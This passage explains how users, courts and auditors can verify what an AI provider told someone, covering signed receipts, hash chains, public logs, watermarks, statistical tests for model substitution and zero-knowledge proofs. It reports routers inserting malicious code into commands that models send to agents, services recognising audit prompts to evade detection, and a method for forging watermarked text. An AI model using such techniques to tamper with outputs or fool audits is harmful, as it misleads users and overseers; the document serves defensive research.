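| Signature | Checks it with the provider's public key |

The man could not change the dose in his copy without invalidating the receipt. The provider could sign and backdate a milder answer, but the man's receipt would still be valid. The court would then have two receipts with the same request number and different answers, and the provider would have to explain why it signed both.

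The man has to keep the exact text. Copying an answer into an email can turn a straight quotation mark into a curly one, which changes the hash, so the chatbot's app should save the text and the receipt together. In *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, the provider signs exactly the bytes it sent. *AEX* first converts the data to a standard form, so the order of the fields and the spaces between them do not matter. Flores avoids this step because two programs might do the conversion differently and disagree about the same signature.

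### How AEX ties an answer to its request

With AEX, a customer's software asks for a signed record by adding one field to its request. If the software marks the record as required, a provider that cannot supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The software can also add a random number to the hash of the request, so that nobody who sees the record can confirm a guess at a short question.

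The software also chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except some named fields, or only some named fields. The last option also records which named fields were missing. Suppose the pharmacy's software names the setting for how randomly the model picks its words, but leaves it out of the request. If a company in between adds a value for it, the hashes will not match.

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

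C₀ = H(request)

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the last value in the chain. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so removing, adding, reordering or changing a piece changes the last value. If the pieces were "Do not take", "20 milligrams" and "without asking your doctor", a user could not drop the first and third and still match the signature.

The provider can also sign the chain at points along the way, because the final signature never arrives if the connection fails halfway. A man whose connection failed after "take 20 milligrams" could then prove that he received those words, and the checking software would report that the answer was cut short. That warning matters because the next words might have been "only if your doctor agrees".

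### When someone else handles the answer

When the pharmacy's assistant adds instructions to a customer's question, under AEX the pharmacy signs a receipt linking the hash of the original request to the hash of the expanded one. If the pharmacy then shortens the provider's answer, it signs another receipt linking the provider's signed original to the version the customer sees.

These receipts show that the pharmacy changed the answer, but they do not reveal the original text or show whether the change was sensible. A court could order the pharmacy or the provider to produce the original and then check its hash. If the original recommended 10 milligrams and the customer saw 20, the pharmacy would be responsible for the difference.

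Many businesses also use a router, a service that takes requests at one address and forwards them to several providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router receives the prompt and the response in readable form, and the customer's software cannot tell whether the router passed on the provider's exact words. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, in which one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands that models sent to agents.

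*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that any defence against bad routers must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and that detection alone is not enough. It combines existing methods in stages, each of which should immediately benefit whoever adopts it. Signed receipts are difficult to introduce because the user gets most of the benefit while the provider does the work and takes on the legal risk.

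Flores explains how receipts would expose a router that charges for an expensive model but uses a cheap one. The router cannot forge the provider's signature, and if it passes on the genuine receipt, the customer will see the cheap model's name. If it removes the receipt, a customer who expects one will notice. Flores therefore has providers declare publicly whether they sign every response. He borrowed the idea from email, where domain owners can publish a policy for messages that fail authentication.

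Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, also start from email signatures, but they have the provider sign only the commands that an agent will carry out. Honest routers often reformat the rest of a response, which would invalidate a signature over the whole. This design could protect an agent from a malicious router, but it would not help the man, because his evidence is a sentence of advice.

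*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes a router that also signs its own record of the route a request took, the price and the complete response. The router's software runs in a protected environment, isolated from the people who administer the service. The provider doesn't need to add a signature, so the record cannot prove what happened before the response reached the router.

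### What signing costs in time

AEX has a working prototype, which ran on one computer with a simulated provider instead of a real language model. All 60 automated tests passed, and so did the checks in all 100 timed runs. The table gives the median time the software took to check an answer.

| Type of answer | Time to check |
|---|---|
| Complete answer, unchanged | 0.50 ms |
| Streamed answer, unchanged | 0.84 ms |
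| Answer to a request that two intermediaries changed | 0.95 ms |
| Complete answer that an intermediary changed | 0.71 ms |
| Streamed answer that an intermediary changed | 1.49 ms |

These times do not show how the system would perform across the internet or with millions of users. Luo and colleagues tested their design on widely used router software and found that it added 0.0167 percent to the response time, or less than 2 milliseconds for a ten-second answer. Wang and Tian measured an added delay of 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when requests were sent one at a time. A user would not notice any of these delays.

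### A public record of commitments

Receipts help only people who keep them, so a provider could also publish a commitment to every answer in an append-only record, a list that anyone can check and that the provider can add to but not rewrite unnoticed. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for decisions such as tax calculations. Whoever relies on an AI system's output first adds to such a record a commitment to the question, the output and a proof that the output follows the rules, and reveals the proof only in an audit. These proofs do not cover ordinary prose, but the same kind of record could hold commitments to a chatbot's answers.

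The record can use the same kind of chain as a streamed answer. Each new value is a hash of the previous value and the new entry, and the provider publishes the latest value every hour. If the provider later deleted the man's entry, every value after that entry would change. Anyone who had saved one of those values when it was published could see that the provider's current list no longer produced it. If the hashes were arranged in a tree instead, the man could check his entry without downloading the whole list. For a billion entries, he would need about 30 hashes.

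A dishonest provider might keep two lists, one with the man's entry to show him and one without it to show a regulator. The lists would have different latest values, and adding the same entries to both would never make them match again, but somebody has to compare the values to notice the difference. The man could send his value to the regulator, or outside organisations could each sign one value an hour and refuse to sign a second. If the provider showed a false list to 1 percent of users, and 300 random users published their values, the chance that all of them had the true list would be about 5 percent (0.99^300). Random comparison would almost certainly miss a false list shown only to the man, so he would have to compare his own value.

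In the New York Times case, such a record would have let the newspapers spot missing or altered logs. When a user deletes a chat, the provider can erase the text and the random number used in the commitment. What remains in the record then reveals nothing about the chat. The provider could blame users for its own deletions, so it would need to keep proof that the user requested the deletion.

The record would also help if someone stole the provider's secret key. Under Flores's proposal, a key that the provider has replaced can still confirm the receipts it signed while in use, but a stolen key invalidates every receipt it signed, whatever the date, because the thief can backdate new ones. The man could therefore lose his evidence because of a theft unrelated to him, and a provider facing many lawsuits might benefit from reporting one. If the public record contained his receipt before the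 theft, a court could still rely on the receipt.

The provider can still leave an answer out of a public record. If the man had a signed receipt in which the provider promised to enter the answer within an hour, he could prove the omission. Without one, he would have no evidence that an entry was missing.

### Marking the text itself

People who copy text usually leave its receipt behind, because the receipt is a separate piece of data. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it is copied along with the text. Detecting it normally requires the provider's secret key, so a third party must send the text to the provider and trust its answer. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark that avoids both problems.

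A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In VOW, the secret key and the two preceding tokens determine whether each possible next token is "green" or "red", and the model favours green ones. About half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance, so an unmarked text with 200 different combinations to check should have about 100 green ones. At the strictest setting that Luan and colleagues tested, the detector reports a mark only if at least 131 are green.

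A hospital that wanted to check a document would do so as follows:

1. Its software converts each combination of tokens into a number h, picks a secret random number r, and sends hʳ to the provider.
2. The provider raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ, with a proof that it used the right key.
3. The software removes r, which leaves hᵏ, and works out from this whether the token is green.
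4. It counts the green tokens and applies the test.

The provider sees only hʳ, which looks random, so it learns how many combinations the hospital is checking but not what they are. It also cannot lie about the result, because it has to publish a signed record before using the watermark that commits it to the key and fixes the rules of the test, and the software rejects any reply that does not fit that key. The provider can refuse to reply, but once the hospital has the replies, a court can repeat the check without the provider.

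VOW detected 99.4 percent of marked texts that were 200 tokens long, and wrongly flagged six out of a million unmarked ones. VOW detected fewer than 10 percent of the marked texts after another model paraphrased them. The mark also slightly reduced the quality of the answers, lowering a small model's score on a set of maths problems from 81 to 78 percent.

The watermark is poor evidence in the disputed case. Changing one token, to turn 10 milligrams into 20, would affect only three combinations, so a long answer would still pass the test. The man could also build a false answer from scratch that passes. Luan and colleagues had a program try up to two candidates for each token and query the detection service to find which were green. All 1,000 of its texts passed, after an average of about 450 queries each. Even a genuine watermark does not show who received the text, when, or in reply to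 what. Luan and colleagues accept that a signed record links a text more directly to the moment of generation, as long as the record stays with the text.

### What a signature leaves open

A provider can run a cheap model and sign a receipt that names an expensive one, and the signature will be valid. Flores acknowledges this but points out that the customer then has lasting evidence of a false claim. That evidence becomes useful once someone can show that a different model answered, for example with statistical tests or a proof of the computation.

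Even if the provider names the model honestly, the receipt may not show which version answered, because the provider can change the model but keep the name, as in Facchini's repeated tests. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights.

AEX also does not rule out a hidden system prompt. The provider could add a cryptographic commitment to that prompt, which would keep the text secret until a court ordered its disclosure. Like TLSNotary, receipts do not stop anyone from asking 1,000 times and publishing only the one bad answer.

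A provider can also sign only some answers. If it didn't sign answers about medicine, for example, users would have no receipt for an answer about a dose. If the provider declared that it signs every answer, users could notice a missing receipt, but the declaration is voluntary.

### Why providers do not sign

No major provider appears to sign ordinary answers in a way that outsiders can check. Luo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags to their responses. Anthropic's API does return a field called "signature" with the model's encrypted reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) tested this field and found that it apparently contains no actual signature. Anthropic's servers reject the encrypted reasoning if a customer alters it, but customers can change the rest of the conversation. OpenAI protects its models' reasoning in a similar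 way. Both companies can evidently add tamper checks to a response, and they use them for the reasoning, which they want to keep secret.

One explanation for the lack of signatures is that providers fear resale, but it comes without evidence that they think this way. If a customer pays a few cents for an analysis of a contract, a signature may make the result worth more to other people because they can check where it came from. They could then use it instead of paying for their own, and the provider would sell fewer answers. But people can already share unsigned answers, and most answers concern one person's situation, such as a man's heart medicine, so few others would buy them. Where a signature does make an answer more valuable, as with a code review that a client has to trust, the provider could charge extra for it.

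Liability seems a stronger reason, though the evidence for it is also indirect. Suppose a provider faces 300 genuine claims and 100 forged ones, and courts accept 40 percent of screenshots, genuine or forged. The provider would lose 160 cases. If it signed every answer, and every genuine claimant had a receipt and won, it would lose all 300 genuine cases and no forged ones. At that acceptance rate, signing would save the provider money only if forged claims outnumbered genuine ones by more than 1.5 to 1. That is more likely for a provider whose model rarely gives harmful advice, so signing should appeal most to the safest providers.

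Privacy is a more reasonable objection. If someone leaks an unsigned chat about an affair or an illness, the user can claim it is fake, but a leaked receipt would make that claim hard to believe. The provider could reduce this risk by giving the receipt only to the user, keeping no copy, and letting the user turn receipts off. It would then need a way to show whether a receipt is missing because the user turned receipts off or because the provider withheld it, perhaps by signing a record of the user's choice.

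Given the measurements, computing time is not a good reason for a provider to refuse to sign receipts. The main expense is protecting the secret keys, keeping old public keys available for years, and supporting receipts in every app and API format. That cost is modest for a large provider but may matter more to a small one.

### What the law or a buyer could require

Luan and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark text their systems generate and make it detectable as artificial. They add that California requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, but only for images, video and audio. Neither rule requires a provider to confirm what it told a particular user. A watermark could satisfy the European rule and still leave the man unable to prove which dose the chatbot recommended.

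A legislature could go further and require a signed receipt for every answer, or at least for answers from systems that give health advice. The law would have to specify what the receipt covers, since a signature over the answer alone would not show what the user had asked. It could also presume that the user's copy is accurate when the receipt is missing, which would give the provider a strong incentive to issue one.

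A large buyer could get the same result through a contract. A health service choosing an assistant for its patients could require the provider to sign every answer, name a fixed version of the model, and keep its public keys available for as long as patients can sue. Patients who used the provider's ordinary chatbot would not benefit unless the provider found it easier to sign answers for everyone.

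## Statistical tests of which model answered

A provider can sign a receipt that names an expensive model even though a cheaper one wrote the answer. An outsider with an ordinary account can check for this by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer comes back. When language models are asked to choose at random, they favor some answers over others, and which ones they favor differs from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

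Auditors compare the service's answers with those of a reference, a copy of the claimed model that they have reason to trust. If the model's weights are public, auditors can run the reference on their own computers. Otherwise they usually have to use the developer's official API.

### A worked test

Suppose an auditor asks for a random number between 1 and 10. The reference answers "7" in 60 percent of trials, and a service that claims to run the same model answers "7" in 45 percent. The gap might be luck. To find out, the auditor divides it by the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both were the same model:

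z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials, and p is the share of "7" across all trials, which is 0.525. With 100 trials each, chance typically produces a gap of about 7 points, so the 15-point gap gives a z of about 2.1. With 400 trials each, the typical chance gap is half as large and z is about 4.2. If both were the same model, a gap at least this large would come up about once in 30 tests with 100 trials each, and about once in 46,000 tests with 400.

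Researchers commonly flag a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which means a z above 1.96. This threshold is too lenient for an auditor who runs many tests. An auditor who checks 20 honest services has a 64 percent chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95^20). A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 20 tests, z then has to exceed about 3.0, and for 1,000 tests about 4.1. The result with 100 trials meets neither threshold, while the result with 400 meets both. The same correction applies to an auditor who tries 20 prompts on one service and reports only the most striking result.

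### What a flag means

A practical test uses several prompts and counts every answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. It collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the reference and 50 from the service. For each prompt, a chi-squared test, which extends the comparison above to many possible answers, gives a p-value. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of answers came from the same model.

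They then combine the five p-values by averaging tan(π(½ − p)) and converting the average back into a single p-value. This helps when a service recognises some of the prompts and sends them to the real model. Suppose four prompts go to the real model and give p-values of 0.5, while the fifth gives 0.0001. The plain average would be 0.4, which would not raise suspicion. The combined p-value is about 0.0005, because tan(π(½ − p)) is very large when p is very small.

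Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, where one was the claimed model and the other gave the answers. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. An audit of those four cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents.

The test also flagged services that ran the right model with different settings. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash an instruction, such as answering in lowercase, the test flagged it in at least 99 of 100 audits. Yet it missed some larger changes to the same model every time. A flag shows that the service behaves differently from the reference, but not that another model is answering. A comparison with the bare model could flag a pharmacy's assistant just for its system prompt, even if the pharmacy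 uses the model it advertises.

### Compressed and mixed models

A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory. This is harder to notice than swapping one model for another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, with 10,000 training samples from each version. The classifiers were right between 48 and 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research had used the same method to tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy.

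Asking the model what it is did not help either. The models usually gave the correct family name, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about their size or quantisation. A system prompt identifying the model as Meta's LLaMA also made it much less likely to give its real name.

Cai and colleagues had more success, though only in some cases, with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If S is the average similarity between two answers drawn at random, then

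MMD² = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

In the earlier example, if both models only ever answer "7" or "3", two answers can be counted as similar when they match. Two answers from the reference match 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), two from the service match 50.5 percent of the time, and one answer from each model matches 49 percent of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49, or 0.045. It would be zero if both models had the same distribution. For longer texts, Cai and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token.

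Two samples from the same model rarely give an MMD² of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance can produce. In a permutation test, the auditor pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two groups, and recalculates MMD². The auditor repeats this 1,000 times and flags the service if the original MMD² is larger than at least 95 percent of the shuffled values.

Using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, this test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. The rate was often only about 5 percent, which is how often the test would flag an honest service. It worked better on larger models, but did little better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the substitute.

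Mixing the two models makes the substitution much harder to detect. In the worked example, if the service uses the substitute for a fifth of its requests, it answers "7" in 57 percent of trials, so the gap to the reference shrinks from 15 points to 3. The auditor then needs about 2,500 trials from each side, instead of 100, to get a z of 2.1. This is affordable when each answer is one word. In simulations of an even mix, Miao and colleagues estimated the substitute's share with a typical error of about 6 points from 50 answers per prompt, and under 2 points from 500. They assumed that the service mixed the models at random and that the auditor had reference answers from the substitute.

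Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. An auditor could see from a single request that the service gives "7" a probability of 0.45 and the reference gives it 0.60, without counting hundreds of answers. Cai and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than text alone. But in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none. Because the provider supplies these figures, it can also fetch them from the real model if it recognises a test.

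### How often a flag is wrong

Bruckner's study is the broadest of these. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random animal or flipping a coin, in four languages, and collected 326,047 responses for $34.44. To compare two models, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions for each prompt and averaged the results. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

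The auditor has to choose how large a distance to tolerate. A stricter limit catches more substitutes but also rejects more honest services. The table gives the error rate at the limit where the test accepts substitutes and rejects honest services at the same rate, with about 15 answers to each prompt.

| Prompts | Questions sent | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
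| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even the lowest error rate is too high for a lawsuit. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services use a substitute. A test with a 7.3 percent error rate would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 of the 950 that don't, so most of the flagged services would be wrongly accused. Repeating the test can rule out chance errors, but it will keep flagging a service that differs from the reference for a harmless reason, such as different software.

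The same model's answers often differ between hosts. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.23 between the same model at two different hosts, and 0.46 between two different models. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's API. Bruckner does not treat these gaps between hosts as evidence of fraud, since updated weights or authorised quantisation can cause them.

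The answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, were at a distance of 0.14 from those of a public Qwen model, as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. This is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, although similar answers to simple prompts do not prove that the weights are the same.

Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, because the hidden reasoning can change which word they choose. His error rates may therefore not apply to some of the most capable models.

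### Unofficial sellers

Bruckner cites a study by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not fit the original weights.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services between September and December 2025.

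Their main tool, LLMmap, sends specially designed questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46 percent, the closest model was not the one advertised. In three more, the right model was closest, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. To measure the tool's errors, the researchers set up three honest services and three dishonest ones. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance cannot explain the 11 mismatches.

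However, LLMmap may have named the wrong substitute in some cases. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small public model. But the services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, and a model that small should have done much worse. The answers were also a poor fit for GLM-4-9B. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so the services may have been running one that was not in it. LLMmap also matched one service's GPT-5-mini to the full GPT-5, which a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute.

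Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly passed the identity test but gave the most worrying result for patients. The versions sold by all three services matched the real Gemini 2.5 Flash most closely, yet they answered only about 37 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84 percent on Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have cut the model's reasoning to save money. An auditor also needs to test the medical answers, because a patient could get dangerous advice from the advertised model as a result of how the seller runs it.

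These findings cover three resellers, mostly run by anonymous operators, and do not show that large providers substitute models. Higher prices did not predict better answers. The findings affect research because a paper that reports how safe GPT-5 is may have tested a different model.

### A secret mark in the summary

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can help set up a more accurate test. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SumMark, which puts a watermark in that summary. A trusted auditor secretly chooses about 30 percent of the vocabulary for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often when it writes summaries. The provider can use the add-on but cannot inspect it.

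Later, the auditor needs only the summary and the name of the claimed model. Suppose genuine summaries of a certain length contain 110 of the secret words on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 70 would have a z-score of −5, and the auditor would flag it. These numbers are invented, but SumMark uses the same calculation.

The researchers tested four small models, three from the Qwen family and one Llama, and set the threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine summaries. SumMark caught 99.9 percent of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5 percent on general questions and 100 percent on programming. In the hardest pairing, it caught 87 percent.

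It was much weaker in three situations:

- Quantisation: SumMark usually noticed when the provider had compressed one of the larger models, but for the smallest Qwen model at 8-bit precision it caught only 11 percent of cases on mathematics and 4 percent on programming.
- Rewriting: when the researchers rewrote the summaries by way of another language, the detection rate on mathematics fell to 79 percent on average and 57 percent for the worst pairing.
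- Forgery: a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model up to 63 percent of the time.

A dishonest provider may be able to cheat without forging the mark, by having the real model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect this. A valid mark beside the advice to take 20 milligrams would not show which model produced that advice. SumMark is therefore most useful where the provider has little reason to cheat, or where a contract or regulator also controls how it produces the answers.

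### When the provider recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other user. A provider could recognise published test prompts, send them to the real model, and use a cheaper one for everybody else. Fifty identical requests for a random colour are easy to notice. Bruckner proposes rewording the prompts for each audit, since there are many ways to ask for a colour, and scattering them among ordinary requests. He has not yet tested whether a model's most common answers stay the same when the wording changes.

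An auditor could also use many ordinary accounts to send questions that real customers ask. This costs more and makes the comparison harder, because longer answers vary in more ways. A court that can order a random sample of real users' logs doesn't need to disguise its questions, because the provider answered those users before anyone planned an audit.

### When the provider is the only source

An auditor who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model for Claude can use Anthropic's API as the reference. If the auditor suspects Anthropic itself, there is no independent reference, because only Anthropic has the weights. Claude bought through a cloud company isn't independent either, since the cloud company gets the model from Anthropic. Comparison with a developer's own reference therefore can't reveal that the developer has sold a cheaper model under an expensive model's name since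 the first day.

An outsider can still test whether the provider is consistent. In the heart medicine case, an auditor could check whether the chatbot the man used and the provider's API behave like the same model. A difference might come only from the chatbot's system prompt, but the provider would have to explain it. The auditor could also compare this month's answers with last month's. This can reveal a change, but it can't show which version is the model the provider named. To establish that, the auditor needs access to the weights or a cryptographic check of the computation.

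Public weights help here because anyone with enough computing power can run the model and create a reference that the provider does not control, even years after the provider stops offering the model.

### When an audit expires

An accurate audit can describe a model that is no longer in use. New York City requires employers to have hiring software independently audited for bias, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini reviewed documents from the companies that serve such models and found that they give between zero and six months' notice of changes. An employer could therefore rely on a valid audit months after the provider had replaced the model.

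The model behind a name can change within weeks. Facchini tested Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026. From 8 October, 24 days later, Google sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini calls this product drift, as opposed to version drift, where the model stays the same. Google documented the switch, but a customer's software would have kept working as if nothing had happened.

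Weak records from Facchini's first audit made the later changes harder to explain. In September 2025, the software did not save the model name each provider returned. For three of the four models, billing records supported the names the program had requested, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The prompt files from 2025 and 2026 were byte-for-byte identical, so changed prompts could not explain why OpenAI's model answered differently a year later. But most settings were the provider's defaults, so a changed default might explain it.

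An auditor who saves the following on the day can answer most of these questions later:

| What to save | What it helps to show later |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts | Whether the questions were the same |
| Every setting, written into the request | Whether a changed default could explain a difference |
| The model name returned, the time and the request number | What the provider claimed to be running |
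| All the raw answers | Whether someone else gets the same result from them |
| Answers to simple prompts such as "pick a number" | Whether the service still behaves as it did |
| Bills and usage records | Whether the provider charged for the model it named |

The auditor should also publish a hash of these files on the same day, and could have a notary attest to some of the sessions.

The simple prompts are most useful for noticing when an audit is out of date. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, 1,000 answers to each of five prompts cost less than a dollar, and checking new answers against them each week costs a few cents. With a 5 percent threshold, 52 weekly checks would produce between two and three false alarms a year. A threshold of 0.1 percent would produce about one every 20 years. The test's sensitivity to changed settings helps, because a new system prompt or default can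 make an audit out of date, just as a new model can.

A provider could still change how a chatbot talks about medicines without affecting which number it picks. The auditor should also repeat some of the original medical questions, and redo the whole audit if either check finds a change. Facchini similarly recommends auditing again when the model changes instead of on fixed dates, and requiring providers to announce those changes.

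Some audit findings remain useful after a model is retired. In all 16 of Facchini's test runs, founders from elite universities got more money than other founders, although the amount varied. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models. If most chatbots told patients to double a dose, a regulator could still act on that finding after a provider had retired one of the models.

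## Proofs that a stated model produced an output

When only the provider has a model's weights, outsiders can test whether its service has changed, but not which model it runs. The provider could tie its answers to one model by publishing a commitment to the weights and then proving that those weights produced a particular answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the prompt and F the calculation that turns a prompt into text. The seed, r, is a random number used to choose among the likely words.

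The provider must not be able to choose the seed. Suppose the chatbot told the man to take 20 milligrams, but with most other seeds the model would have recommended 10. The provider could try seeds until the model wrote the harmless answer, then produce a valid proof for it. In Sable, the seed depends on a random number from the user's software, so each request has only one correct answer. The man would still need a signature or a witnessed session to show that the provider sent him the answer.

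### Hiding the weights

A court could give the weights to an expert it trusts, who would rerun the model and compare its output with the original. Zero-knowledge proofs let people check which model produced an output when the provider will not give them access to its weights.

To make such a proof, the provider writes the calculation as a long list of equations, for instance that a certain number is the product of a weight and an input. It commits to all the numbers in them. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the errors, meaning the differences between the two sides of each equation. They are all zero if the provider calculated correctly. Instead of checking them one by one, the checker picks a random number s and tests whether

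e₁ + e₂s + e₃s² + … + eₙsⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, at most n − 1 values of s satisfy this equation. Sable draws its random numbers from at least about 2¹²⁴ possible values. With a billion equations, a false calculation would pass this test less than once in 10²⁸ attempts. The provider must commit to its numbers before it learns s, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

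Real systems run several rounds of such tests until only a few values remain to be looked up in the commitments. The provider can mix random numbers into those values so that they reveal nothing about the weights. If the software calculates s from a hash of the commitments, the provider can produce the proof without a checker present, and a court can verify it years later.

Sable omits the masking. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Even with masking, the provider still reads the user's prompt, as *NanoZK* (2026) points out.

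### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a calculation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes that as a partial implementation that covers a single token. Its own system proves whole answers, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. At the slower rate, a 300-token answer would take about three and a half minutes to prove. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

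These rates depend heavily on the hardware and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve's software, running on a 32-thread processor, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2, or about 9 tokens a minute. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only about 1.8, because much of the time goes to the weights. Lim and Yong (2026) took advantage of this in *Seal, Then Sample* by packing twelve requests to a small model into one proof, which took 6.5 times less work than twelve separate proofs.

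In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. By November, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model than GPT-2, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost about 6 cents. Part of this speed comes from leaving out the masking.

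Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that does hide the weights. It ran on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, and Solberg reports a speed of about 111 tokens a second on one chip. By default, however, a FlashProve proof confirms only the next token after a stretch of text. A reply that someone has cut short also passes, so "take 20 milligrams" would pass even if the model had continued with "only if your doctor agrees".

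The larger problem for providers is that these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals because chips handle them faster. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the usual version in 86.3 percent of cases. If the disagreements were independent, the two versions would write the same 20 tokens only about 5 percent of the time (0.863²⁰). The whole-number version may be almost as good, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But a proof about the whole-number version would not show what the usual version told the man, so the provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version from the start.

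In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to prove the usual calculation by allowing for rounding and checking random parts of it. With the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even in a weaker mode that checks about half as many random parts, proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

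### Checking a few intermediate values

A model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers before it picks each word. If the provider records some of them, anyone with the weights can recalculate those numbers and compare. A plain hash of the numbers would not work, because different chips round differently and two runs of the same model on the same input would give different hashes.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest values from the model's last layer, which rounding hardly affects, and tolerates small differences when a checker recomputes them. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 2.6 KB for a 300-token answer. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the text and can process all the tokens at once. In tests with three small public models, the method caught every change of model,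 prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

But if the weights are public, the man could forge such a record. He could write "take 20 milligrams" himself, run the model over that text, and record the values. They would match even if the model would never have chosen those words. So the provider has to sign the record when it sends the answer. The checker also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions.

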